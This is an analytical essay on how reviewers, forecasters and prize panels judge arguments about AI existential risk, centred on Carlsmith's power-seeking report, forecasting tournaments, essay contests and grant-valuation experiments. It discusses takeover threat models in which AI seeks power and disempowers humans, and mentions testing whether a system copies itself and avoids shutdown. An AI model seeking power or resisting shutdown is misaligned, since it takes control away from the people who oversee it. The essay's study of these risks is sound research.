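Cooper and colleagues' raters scored one objection at a time, but a funder usually has to judge a whole argument. Few long arguments about AI risk have had as many reviewers as *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Joe Carlsmith drafted in 2021 for his employer, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Thirteen invited readers reviewed it, twelve publicly. By May 2023, 21 superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-range forecasting questions) had also reviewed it.

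Most of the numbers these reviewers gave are probabilities that a claim is true, not scores for how well Carlsmith argued for it. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Open Philanthropy asked the invited readers for "rough subjective probabilities" and warned that the claims were imprecise. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, called the report "clear, extensive, and well-reasoned", yet gave its conclusion a probability of over 77%, about fifteen times Carlsmith's own. The published answers also don't include what each reader believed beforehand, so it's impossible to tell from them how much the report changed anyone's views.

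### Six premises

The report is about AI systems that have advanced capabilities, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what gaining power would do for them. Its argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true:

1. Timelines: it will become possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. Incentives: there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
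3. Alignment difficulty: it will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that do, but still look attractive to deploy.
4. High-impact failures: some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and cause great harm, say over $1 trillion of damage.
5. Disempowerment: this will grow until nearly all humans have permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe: that loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

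Carlsmith gave each premise a probability and multiplied:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051

The report put the risk at about 5%. According to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, Carlsmith raised the estimate to over 10% a year later.

The table compares his original figures with the reviewers'. The invited reviewers' columns cover the ten who answered the premises separately and clearly, though one of them skipped the last premise. They exclude Soares, who merged several premises, and another reviewer whose answers were ambiguous (one answer could have meant either "over 99%" or "over 0.99%").

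| Premise | Carlsmith | Invited reviewers, median | Invited reviewers, range | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% | 10% to 90% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 20% to 90% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 0.1% to 80% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 64% | 10% to 95% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 57% | 0.5% to 95% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 90% | 50% to 98% | 40% |
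| Product of the six | 5% | 10% | | 0.2% |
| Overall answer | 5% | 3% | 0.00002% to 65% | 1% |

### What the invited reviewers disagreed about

All twelve public reviewers gave an overall probability. The highest, from Soares, was almost four million times the lowest, from the philosopher David Thorstad. The middle six estimates ranged from 0.5% to 12%, still a wide range for people who had read the same report.

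Thorstad's overall figure was so low because of two answers, 0.1% for alignment difficulty and 0.5% for disempowerment. If both had been 40%, as Carlsmith's were, Thorstad's overall figure would have been 0.7%, higher than those of three other reviewers. Multiplying the answers makes the overall figure very sensitive to small ones, so the most extreme figures may reflect one or two unusual judgments among otherwise ordinary ones.

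Thorstad had asked for a more positive argument for instrumental convergence, the thesis that systems with very different goals would tend to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad (2026) develops this objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, arguing that the case for existential risk needs a strong version of the thesis and that none of the leading defences establishes it. Other readers can check this judgment of the argument by going through those defences, but it doesn't lead directly to a figure of 0.1% for alignment difficulty. If an argument for a claim fails, the claim is still as probable as it was without the argument, so a reader needs some other reason to think it very unlikely. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, was also sceptical of instrumental convergence as the report stated it, but gave alignment difficulty 15%, 150 times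 as high.

Other reviewers also drew opposite conclusions from the same consideration. Five of the twelve discussed warning shots, smaller failures that would alert people to the danger in time. An anonymous software engineer expected these and other feedback to prevent most serious failures, and gave the fourth premise 10%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, thought suitable warnings could fail to come in many ways, and gave the same premise 90%, though each had considered the point the other relied on most.

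Some reviewers questioned whether the outcome would be bad. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the last premise a probability of only 50%, because AI systems that escaped human control might have values only slightly different from ours, or even better. Christian Tarsney thought that if AI systems did disempower humans, it might be that humans should have given them power voluntarily. These disagreements are partly ethical, so no forecast could settle them.

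The reviewers' probabilities differed partly because terms were unclear. In the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Garfinkel wrote that he and Carlsmith still hadn't understood each other's views about planning, even after a written review and reply. They then discussed AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. Garfinkel thought a system plans if it can keep improving a decision by thinking for longer, without further training. AlphaGo does this when it searches through possible moves, but not when it plays the first move its network suggests. Carlsmith thought it was enough for the system's output to depend on something like simulations of what would happen, which a large enough network might run internally. The two had been giving probabilities to different claims about "planning". Cooper and colleagues' raters had also been divided by differences of interpretation.

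People also differ in how they turn ignorance into a number. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. You know that one of its six sides has a star and that three others might. If someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, 1/6 is a reasonable answer, but if they ask whether a star could come up, 4/6 is reasonable. Similarly, two reviewers who know the same things about AI could give different numbers if one counts only established routes to catastrophe and the other counts every route that nobody has ruled out.

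We can't calculate an intraclass correlation from these reviews, because that requires ratings of several works and the reviewers all read the same one. Reviewers who disagree widely about Carlsmith's report might still rank ten reports on AI risk similarly.

### What judging in steps reveals and distorts

The superforecasters first reviewed the report separately. They then questioned each other's views on a shared platform, where some of their colleagues added forecasts, and updated their answers for the last time in May 2023. Their final medians multiply to

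0.80 × 0.90 × 0.58 × 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.002

or about 0.2%, roughly a twenty-fifth of Carlsmith's figure.

This difference came from the last three premises, which a single overall score would not have shown. The superforecasters gave the first three premises together a probability of 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. If those premises are true, the superforecasters' figures for the remaining three imply a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, compared with Carlsmith's 25%. Compared with Carlsmith, they thought people were more likely to build dangerous systems, but that those systems were about fifty times less likely to lead to catastrophe.

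When asked directly for the probability that all six premises were true, however, the superforecasters gave a median of 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. Each forecaster could still have been consistent, because the median of people's products can differ from the product of their medians. Suppose there are only two premises. Ann gives both of them 10%, Ben gives them 10% and 90%, and Cara gives them 90% and 10%. Their own products are 1%, 9% and 9%, so the median product is 9%. But the median for each premise is 10%, and multiplying these medians gives 1%.

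The invited reviewers' figures have a gap in the other direction. Their medians for the premises multiply to 10%, but their median overall answer was about 3%, even though nearly every reviewer's overall answer matched the product of their own figures. Half of the ten reviewers gave at least one premise 25% or less, and one low figure is enough to make a product small. But they doubted different premises, so none of the medians is low. An organiser who wants a panel's overall view should therefore multiply each judge's figures and then combine the results.

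Individual reviewers' answers are better evidence that splitting an argument into steps distorts judgment. Garfinkel's probabilities for the steps multiplied to 0.4%, which surprised him, because he would have predicted a couple of percent. Kokotajlo's multiplied to 44%, but he gave an overall estimate of 65% because he distrusted the method.

The usual name for this worry is the multiple-stage fallacy. Soares and Kokotajlo both raised it against the report. Reviewers may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability because that seems overconfident. They may also forget that each premise assumes the earlier ones. For example, if people have already deployed systems that caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, such systems are probably hard to control, and that should raise the probability of the next step.

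This caution can greatly reduce the overall estimate. Six premises at 95% each give a combined probability of 74%, but a reviewer who lowers each one to 80% gets 26%. One commenter on the reviews pointed out that even under a rule of never going above 99%, adding ten practically certain premises would cut any estimate by about a tenth.

The direction of the error depends on what the author breaks into steps. Soares thought it would be more natural to list the things that must all go right for humanity to survive. If there were six and a cautious reviewer gave each an 80% chance, the chance of survival would be 26% and the risk 74%. Eli Lifland, another invited reviewer, similarly wanted the report to cover how the world could reach a state where nobody would deploy a dangerous system. He thought its focus on avoiding a catastrophe made it easy to forget how many developers would have to be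 careful.

Carlsmith replied in the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that leaving a claim whole can cause the opposite error, because it can hide how many things must all be true. He later agreed with Garfinkel that the number of premises might have biased estimates downward. Both points are reasonable, and the reviews can't show which error is larger, because nobody knows the right answer. The higher, direct estimates may also be biased, since someone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely may say 1%, the smallest figure that comes naturally. In a survey of the public linked to a 2022 forecasting tournament, people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages, although the examples in the question may also have influenced them.

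A reviewer's general optimism or pessimism may also affect their answers to several premises. Among the ten invited reviewers in the table, answers on alignment difficulty and disempowerment correlate at 0.8, or 0.7 without Thorstad. These premises address different questions, since the first is about whether safe systems are hard to build and the second is about whether dangerous ones could take over once they had caused serious harm. Some considerations bear on both, such as how competently people would respond, but general optimism or pessimism would produce the same pattern. Other pairs of premises are more weakly correlated (0.5 for timelines and alignment difficulty, 0.2 for alignment difficulty and high-impact failures), and ten people are too few to be confident about any of these figures.

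Even the recorded numbers needed some interpretation. One superforecaster gave two sets of forecasts because "strategic awareness" could mean two things, and Carlsmith averaged the two sets for the public spreadsheet. For another, the original data had 0.01% on several questions. Based on the written review, Carlsmith thought these should have been answers such as "less than 0.5%" or no answer.

The superforecasters' reviews did not change Carlsmith's mind much. He found their written arguments unpersuasive and wasn't sure how far to defer to their numbers without better arguments, especially on the last premise, which he considered largely philosophical. But he suspected that people mostly agree on which considerations matter and differ in how much weight they give them. Good forecasters may be best at this weighting, and their written reasons may not show it. If so, anyone who reads only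 the reviewers' comments will miss some of what the reviewers know.

### Months of argument

Carlsmith's reviewers had little contact with people who disagreed with them. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was meant to provide more. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts on various risks forecast dangers to humanity, first alone and then in teams, with prizes for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Hadshar reports these median forecasts for AI by 2100:

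| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of humans die within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans survive | 0.38% | 3% |

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that neither side materially changed the other's views during four months of discussion. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, which is easier when no result will soon prove anyone wrong.

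Some participants had a simpler explanation, which was that people had hardly discussed the arguments. One disputed that superforecasters had considered them in any depth, and said that "barely any arguing happened", at least in their own group. Another recalled that the superforecasters and experts didn't meet until months into the tournament, and that by then posting was optional. A third thought comment threads were a poor format for such complicated subjects. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The tournament therefore shows that this procedure failed to produce agreement, but it doesn't show whether serious discussion would have produced it.

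The expert group wasn't neutral either. The effective altruism movement has promoted concern about AI risk for years, and about 42% of the experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. If the two groups had converged, some of the agreement might only have meant that one community had persuaded the other.

The long-range questions will not be resolved for decades, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting other participants' forecasts well. Those who did best gave lower estimates of the risks. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median for extinction caused by AI was 0.088%, and among the top fifth of AI experts (only five people) it was 0.24%. This is weak evidence that lower estimates are more accurate, since the method uses knowledge of other people's views as a proxy for knowledge of the future. Superforecasters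 scored higher mainly because they were better at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known for years.

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the tournament, tried a more intensive method called adversarial collaboration. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, because they disagreed strongly. Over eight weeks, the two sides read background material, talked online and by video, and looked together for the sources of their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. The institute published the results in 2024.

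Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the discussions. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because AI risk had begun getting more attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

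Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation for their continued disagreement. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about a third of the participants in other collaborations did report that someone's beliefs had shifted, while a quarter reported no shift and the rest said it was complicated. But those scholars could often run a study together, whereas the two sides of the AI debate had no experiment that would settle their question.

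The two sides looked for events by 2030 that would change their minds. In the project's example of a useful event, a sceptic puts the risk at 1% and the chance of the event at 20%. The sceptic would raise the risk estimate to 3.4% if the event happened and lower it to 0.4% if it didn't. The best question the two sides found was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI system had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

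The two sides differed about what kind of argument should count. The concerned group gave weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, whereas the sceptics doubted that such arguments were useful for forecasting and wanted real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. The sceptics also assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species had driven others extinct. A sceptic and a concerned participant might therefore agree that every step in a careful theoretical essay follows, but score it very differently on how much it should affect a reader's beliefs. This is an inference, because the project collected forecasts and did not collect scores for arguments.

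How much the groups disagreed also depended heavily on the question. When the organisers asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a large and lasting fall in human wellbeing, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The groups still differed on when AI would replace humans as the main force determining what happens. The concerned group's median year was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

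### Whether a track record helps to choose between them

A funder who can't settle the argument might prefer judges who have been right about other things. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to the results AI systems achieved on four tests, and experts had given 24.6%. One of those results was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

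This counts somewhat against the superforecasters as judges of arguments about AI. But across all the questions with known answers, which also covered topics such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither did better than a simple rule that extended past trends. More importantly, participants' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks, so the results gave no reason to trust either the worried or the unworried participants more.

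The Forecasting Research Institute has since started a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, with over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public. *Introducing LEAP* reports the first results, from November 2025, in which experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how fast these would come. The institute also had to correct its account of one question, which had asked respondents to predict how other people would later judge AI progress. Such a prediction is easy to mistake for a probability of the progress itself.

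The survey of May and June 2026 suggests that experts and superforecasters agree more closely about less extreme harms. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did at least $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. These medians can hide a lot of disagreement within each group, but they suggest that superforecasters don't simply dismiss harm from AI.

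The survey also included a question about a catastrophe in which AI kills over 10% of humanity. In their written explanations, the forecasters disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective measures before the harm became that great. Carlsmith's invited reviewers had disagreed about this years earlier.

### When readers rate the writing itself

In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences to read or watch several introductions to AI risk. The researchers rated from 1 to 7 how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Across the three ratings, a series of posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt came first. A text by Ajeya Cotra came near the bottom and one by Carlsmith came last, although Gates and Burns thought highly of both and knew that they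 were popular among effective altruists. The researchers often complained that the readings were too philosophical or speculative and wanted more empirical evidence.

The two groups of informed readers had strikingly different tastes, but this does not show that Carlsmith's argument was weaker. Agreement reflects a reader's opinion of the conclusion, and a reader can like a text or learn from it without finding its argument strong. Steinhardt's posts were easier to agree with because they mostly explained how AI systems change as they grow, and only part of the last one was about risk. The readings also differed in length, format and author. One commenter suggested repeating the study with the authors' names swapped, because researchers may call an idea deep if it comes from someone they respect but speculative if it comes from a stranger. One of the rated items, which tied for second place,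 was a talk by Gates. The participants knew who was running the survey, though they seemed willing to criticise the talk.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came closer to measuring both things. Of the 1,090 people invited, 111 took part, mostly academic researchers in machine learning. Each read one of four short texts, assigned at random: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell about alignment, a vivid scenario by Aschenbrenner, an older warning about technology in general, or a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements about AI before and after reading. They also said whether they found the text's arguments and evidence "plausible and convincing", which is a rough rating of the argument.

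Russell's excerpt did best on that question. But none of the readings changed people's views by a statistically significant amount, and Aschenbrenner's scenario had much the same effect as the news article. Only 87 people reached that part of the survey, about 22 per reading, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

Field found two clusters of beliefs among experts. One group saw AI as a tool that people can always switch off, and the other saw it as an agent that may develop its own drives to survive and gain control. The first group knew less about AI safety concepts. Only 21% of participants said they knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well, and participants who knew the concept better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research.

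That may be true for some people, but the evidence is weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it. And about a tenth of the participants were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship, who would be familiar with the ideas and concerned about the risks. In the adversarial collaboration, sceptics who spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and could explain the other side's case hardly changed their minds.

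The answers Field collected also show how easily a single question can give a misleading picture of a judge's views. Before the reading, 43% of participants agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Those participants could have given an essay a low rating for exaggerating the danger and still recommended funding its author.

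## Prize panels and funders judging AI safety work

Unlike Carlsmith's reviewers, prize panels and funders have to use their judges' opinions to decide who gets money. A few have published enough about how they did this to show where their judges differed. None of the panels described here had a second panel judge the same work, so nobody knows how often a second panel would have made the same decisions.

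### The AI Worldviews Contest

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered $225,000 for essays that might change its views on when transformative AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Schukraft, in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reports 135 entries and six winners, who each received $25,000 to $50,000. One winning essay argued that financial markets don't expect transformative AI within 30 years. Another argued that AI systems are less than 1% likely to become deceptive by default. A third, by Freitas-Groff, reviewed reference classes for AI takeover.

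The judges did not accept every argument in the winning essays, and they sometimes liked an essay because it argued crisply for a conclusion they rejected. Schukraft also wrote that a different panel could reasonably have picked different winners.

As a rough estimate, two panels would share about 1.7 of their six winners on average if they agreed as well as the NeurIPS committees did and scores followed a bell curve. Two panels choosing at random would share about 0.3. Nobody has measured whether judges of these essays agree more or less than NeurIPS reviewers, so the true figure could be well above or below 1.7.

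A single judge may also have had a lot of influence. Under Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules*, one or two judges first checked that each essay was a serious attempt. Between one and four judges then chose at least 24 finalists, so one person could have eliminated more than 100 essays. Up to eight judges chose the winners. The rules required blind grading only in the first round, which did not rank the essays.

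### Scores for changing a judge's mind

Judges gave each essay two scores from 0 to 10. The first, weighted 67%, was for uncovering considerations that changed the judge's beliefs about the threat from artificial general intelligence (AGI) or the probability that AGI would arrive by 2043. The second, weighted 33%, was for clarifying the concepts involved.

The first criterion builds in disagreement, because an argument can't change the beliefs of a judge who has already taken it into account. Suppose Ann and Ben both think an essay makes a sound and important point. Ann had never thought of it and lowers her estimate of the risk from 20% to 10%. Ben thought of it last year, when he made the same change, so the essay doesn't move him at all. Ann gives it 8 for changing her beliefs and Ben gives it 1. Both give it 6 for clarity about concepts. The totals are

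Ann: 0.67 × 8 + 0.33 × 6 = 7.3

Ben: 0.67 × 1 + 0.33 × 6 = 2.7

Ann and Ben now agree about both the risk and the argument, yet their scores are almost five points apart. Cooper and colleagues avoid this in their rubric by telling raters not to mark an objection down because they already knew it.

A judge's initial estimate of the risk matters even if the argument is new to everyone. If an argument should halve the odds of a catastrophe, a judge who began at 50% will fall to 33%, while one who began at 2% will fall to about 1%. The rules don't specify whether judges should measure this change in percentage points, which would be 17 for the first judge and 1 for the second, or in odds, which would be the same for both.

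The criterion also favours essays that challenge the panel. The winning essays were more sceptical of AI risk than the organisers, who said this was unsurprising because they had been looking for the best challenges to their own views. They added that the winners together had not changed the judges' views very much. This suggests that even the best essays did only moderately well on the main criterion. If so, small differences between judges could easily have decided who won.

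Outside the contest, Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000, more than any essay received, for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It called the tournament the best recent challenge to its views on AI. The tournament had also collected arguments, but the superforecasters' low estimates may have been at least as hard for the funder to dismiss as any single argument.

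### Whether outsiders should have judged

All the judges were employees or contractors of Open Philanthropy. When the organisers invited questions, Thorstad, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, asked for a broader panel, because effective altruists tend to have strong and unusual views about AI. The organisers were also concerned about groupthink. They expected most entries to come from people who shared their basic worldview, and feared that they might miss an excellent point made in an unfamiliar style. They had considered outside judges but decided against them because they wanted the essays to update their own thinking, and an outsider would find it harder to represent their point of view.

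Thorstad replied that there is a difference between arguments that Open Philanthropy finds compelling and arguments that are compelling. Several commenters sided with the organisers. One pointed out that if the panel included a social conservative, an essay might win with arguments that appealed to that judge but were no use to Open Philanthropy.

I think both sides are right about different questions. If the aim is to find essays that change Open Philanthropy's mind, its staff are almost by definition the right judges. But winning is then weak evidence that an essay's argument is good, because a persuasive essay can change someone's mind and still be wrong. Readers who treat the prize as a mark of quality need to know whether people who started with different views would also have been impressed.

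### Judges who explained themselves

A smaller contest in 2024 shows more of what judges disagree about. It drew 90 entries and offered $25,000 for essays on automating wisdom and philosophy, partly in the hope that AI systems could help people avoid large mistakes. AI Impacts' *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* lists four criteria: an important topic, good analysis or valuable new ideas, clear and suitably cautious writing, and whether the judges were excited to see others build on the essay. AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* includes signed, often critical comments on individual winners from three of the four judges.

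The organisers had planned a first prize of $10,000 and a second of $5,000. After long discussions, the judges agreed more about which four essays were best than about their order, so the organisers split $20,000 between the four according to the judges' average views. The winners received $7,000, $6,000, $4,000 and $3,000. This is a sensible way to handle an uncertain ranking, because a small difference in the judges' opinions changes the payments only slightly. Under the original plan, it could have moved $5,000 from one author to another.

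The judges' comments show several kinds of disagreement. Rudolf Laine won the top prize for an essay that connected wisdom with solutions people or cultures have built up from past experience, as opposed to answers worked out on the spot. Bradford Saad, a philosopher on the panel, found that this contrast explained much of the difference between wisdom and intelligence. David Manley, another philosopher and judge, thought that wise judgment has more to do with careful, explicit reasoning, which Laine's contrast places with working out answers on the spot.

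The two judges disagreed about the quality of the analysis in Chris Leong's essay on training AI systems to be wise. Saad thought it did "an exceptionally good job" of considering rival proposals. Chi Nguyen, one of Cooper and colleagues' raters, called the analysis reasonable but said it didn't stand out. Both described Gabriel Recchia's essay, which proposed building more datasets, as straightforward, but Saad wanted to encourage work of that type, while Nguyen would have liked it to be more original or more detailed.

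Saad also noticed that ratings of originality depend heavily on what the judge has read. Saad already knew many of the interesting ideas in an essay by Thane Ruthenis from the writings of the rationalist community, an online movement interested in reasoning and AI. Saad suspected that a philosopher who didn't know those writings would greatly overrate the essay's originality. The problem is similar to Ann and Ben's, but here a judge may understand that originality is relative to the literature and still not know enough of it.

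The judges also disagreed about whether a flaw mattered. One runner-up essay argued that AI models need a particular kind of deductive reasoning to do philosophy well. Manley objected that it used "deduction" in two different senses. Nguyen said the judges had discussed this but thought the essay still identified a distinct ability. Nguyen worried that improving this ability might do more harm than good by making AI systems more dangerous, a concern that applies even if the essay's argument is sound.

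We can't tell from these comments how reliable the panel was. The judges wrote them only about the winners, after discussing the entries, and AI Impacts did not publish each judge's scores. We would need those scores from before the discussion, for the losing essays as well as the winners.

### How much better is one document than another?

In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), Nuño Sempere of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute collected separate judgments from six researchers in the effective altruism movement on the value of 15 documents, not all of them about AI risk. The documents ranged from a comment on an internet forum to Claude Shannon's paper that founded information theory, and included *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on AI risk. Using an app that showed two documents at a time, each researcher estimated how many times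 as valuable one was as the other. Each spent one or two hours on the task.

The researchers ranked the documents in fairly similar orders but disagreed enormously about how much more valuable some were than others. Fin Moorhouse's values covered 5.1 orders of magnitude, so he rated the best document about 130,000 times as valuable as the worst. Gavin Leech's values covered 12.6 orders of magnitude, a ratio of about 4 trillion.

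Even when judges rank projects in a similar order, differences in how much more valuable they think one project is than another can change which one they would fund first. If project A costs ten times as much as project B, a judge who thinks A is 100 times as valuable will fund A first, while a judge who thinks A is three times as valuable will fund B first.

Individual researchers also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin judged one document to be twice as valuable as a second, the second 100 times as valuable as a third, and the third twice as valuable as a fourth. These answers imply a ratio of 400 (2 × 100 × 2) between the first and the fourth, but Yagudin gave 33 when comparing those two directly in the app. For one pair, Leech's answers implied a ratio of either 10 or 50,000, depending on which comparisons were used.

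Sempere had hoped to use the group's average as a standard for valuing other research, but became more sceptical of the idea. The statistician Jonas Moss analysed the same answers and was impressed by how closely the researchers agreed. *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* (Moss, 2022) first estimates the values that best fit each researcher's comparisons. On a logarithmic scale, the six researchers' agreement on these values was 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between pairs of researchers ranged from 0.40 for Moorhouse and Leech to 0.91 for Leech and Yagudin.

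The 0.70 figure is high partly because the documents were so different, and the researchers would probably agree much less about 15 typical grant applications. Moss also found that a typical comparison differed from the researcher's own fitted values by a factor of about 2.4, which matters little when two documents' values differ by a factor of a million but a great deal when they are close.

Some of the disagreement between researchers was probably about method. In the comments, Leech defended a gap of 11 orders of magnitude between *Superintelligence* and a short encyclopedia entry. Leech judged that the entry had 100,000 times fewer readers, concerned an issue over 1,000 times less important and made 1,000 times fewer new points, then multiplied the three factors. A judge who agreed with every factor but didn't think they should all be multiplied would report a much smaller gap.

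The question was also unclear, and some researchers didn't know whether to credit a document with everything that followed from it or only with what wouldn't have happened otherwise. Under the second reading, the value of Shannon's paper depends on how soon somebody else would have invented information theory. Linch Zhang, another participant, doubted having any useful intuition about such effects without thinking deeply, because most of a document's value depends on a few specific events, such as whether it led a funder to make a better decision.

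### Nine grants and an hour's discussion

Leech suggested that the researchers discuss their largest disagreements and then answer again, expecting this to bring them closer to a consensus. A few months later, Sempere (2022) tried something similar in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*. Six people, including four from the first experiment, estimated how valuable nine of Open Philanthropy's grants had turned out to be. The grants had funded work such as research at Oxford on the global politics of AI and a fellowship for AI researchers.

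Five of the six participants valued every grant in two ways. They compared pairs of grants, as before. They also compared each grant with a similar reference grant, and then compared the reference grants with a year's work by Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher. They gave each estimate as a range they thought was 90% likely to contain the right answer.

In 19 of 45 cases, the same person's two ranges for the same grant did not overlap. One participant's ranges failed to overlap for six of the nine grants and another's for only one. If the ranges had been 90% reliable, with independent errors and similar widths, we would expect about one of the 45 pairs not to overlap. The observed rate suggests that the ranges were roughly three times too narrow, measured in orders of magnitude. Much of the apparent disagreement between two judges may therefore be uncertainty that each has but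 doesn't report.

About a month later the participants discussed the grants for an hour and gave new estimates, this time dividing about 100 units of value between the grants. Sempere found the final estimates fairly similar, and gives the example of the Oxford grant, for which all six ranges overlapped. But ranges can overlap without being similar. One of the six ran from 0.1 to 1,000, which overlaps with almost anything, and two others, −16 to 54 and 48 to 90, shared only the values between 48 and 54.

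Sempere suggests that the estimates may have converged because participants learned the same relevant facts from each other, such as what a grant's recipients went on to do, or because they gave in to social pressure. Deferring to whoever knows most about each grant can improve a group's estimates. On balance, Sempere regards the convergence as weak evidence that the estimates became more accurate. Leech had warned after the first experiment that discussion would be less useful if some participants were more persuasive or had higher status than others.

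A separate group could help to tell these explanations apart, as with Cooper and colleagues' raters. Sempere suggested having another group or person make independent estimates, but the experiment didn't include this.

The later agreement may also have less interesting explanations. Sempere had given all the participants a briefing that included some opinions about the grants, and some participants complained about this. One commenter said that agreement based on the organiser's own views was not reassuring. The new way of answering was also easier than the old one. One participant thought the later agreement came mostly from common sense and moving points between grants, and not at all from the earlier comparisons. One person had missed the discussion and only read the notes.

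Another participant called the results "clearly mediocre" and said that most of the group had probably never had to estimate the relative value of such projects. That makes the experiment a poor guide to what experienced grantmakers could do with more time. Sempere guesses that funders in the effective altruism movement are about as inconsistent as the participants, but nobody has given them the same test.

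For important decisions, Sempere recommends spelling out how a grant is supposed to help and estimating each step. This makes the reasoning easier to criticise, but it doesn't guarantee a stable answer. Sempere's own quick estimate of how much the Oxford group reduced existential risk was 0.081%, and rose to 0.52% when ranges replaced single numbers. The single numbers actually multiply to 0.16%:

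0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.0016

### A fund that doesn't need agreement

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly recommends grants for the entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn, allows for disagreement among its evaluators, called recommenders. Each recommender estimates how much good another dollar would do at each applicant. They discuss and revise these estimates, and an algorithm uses them to divide the money. *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* explains that the process generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that every recommender is excited about, so the grants don't represent the group's average opinion. Recommenders who strongly object to a grant can publicly disown it, though nobody did so in that round.

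The Survival and Flourishing Fund had twelve recommenders in 2025, with six in a main track, three in a freedom track and three in a fairness track. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* gives each track's recommendations, along with those of a simulated recommender that averages all the recommenders' estimates.

| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Simulated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
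| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
| SecureDNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 |

Of the 88 recommendations listed, 33 had money from only one of the three tracks and nine had money from all three. This small overlap doesn't necessarily show sharp disagreement, because the amounts are not independent ratings. Once one track has funded an organisation well, another dollar there does less good, so a recommender who admires the organisation may reasonably give it nothing. The tracks also had different purposes, although the fund says that recommenders often crossed between them.

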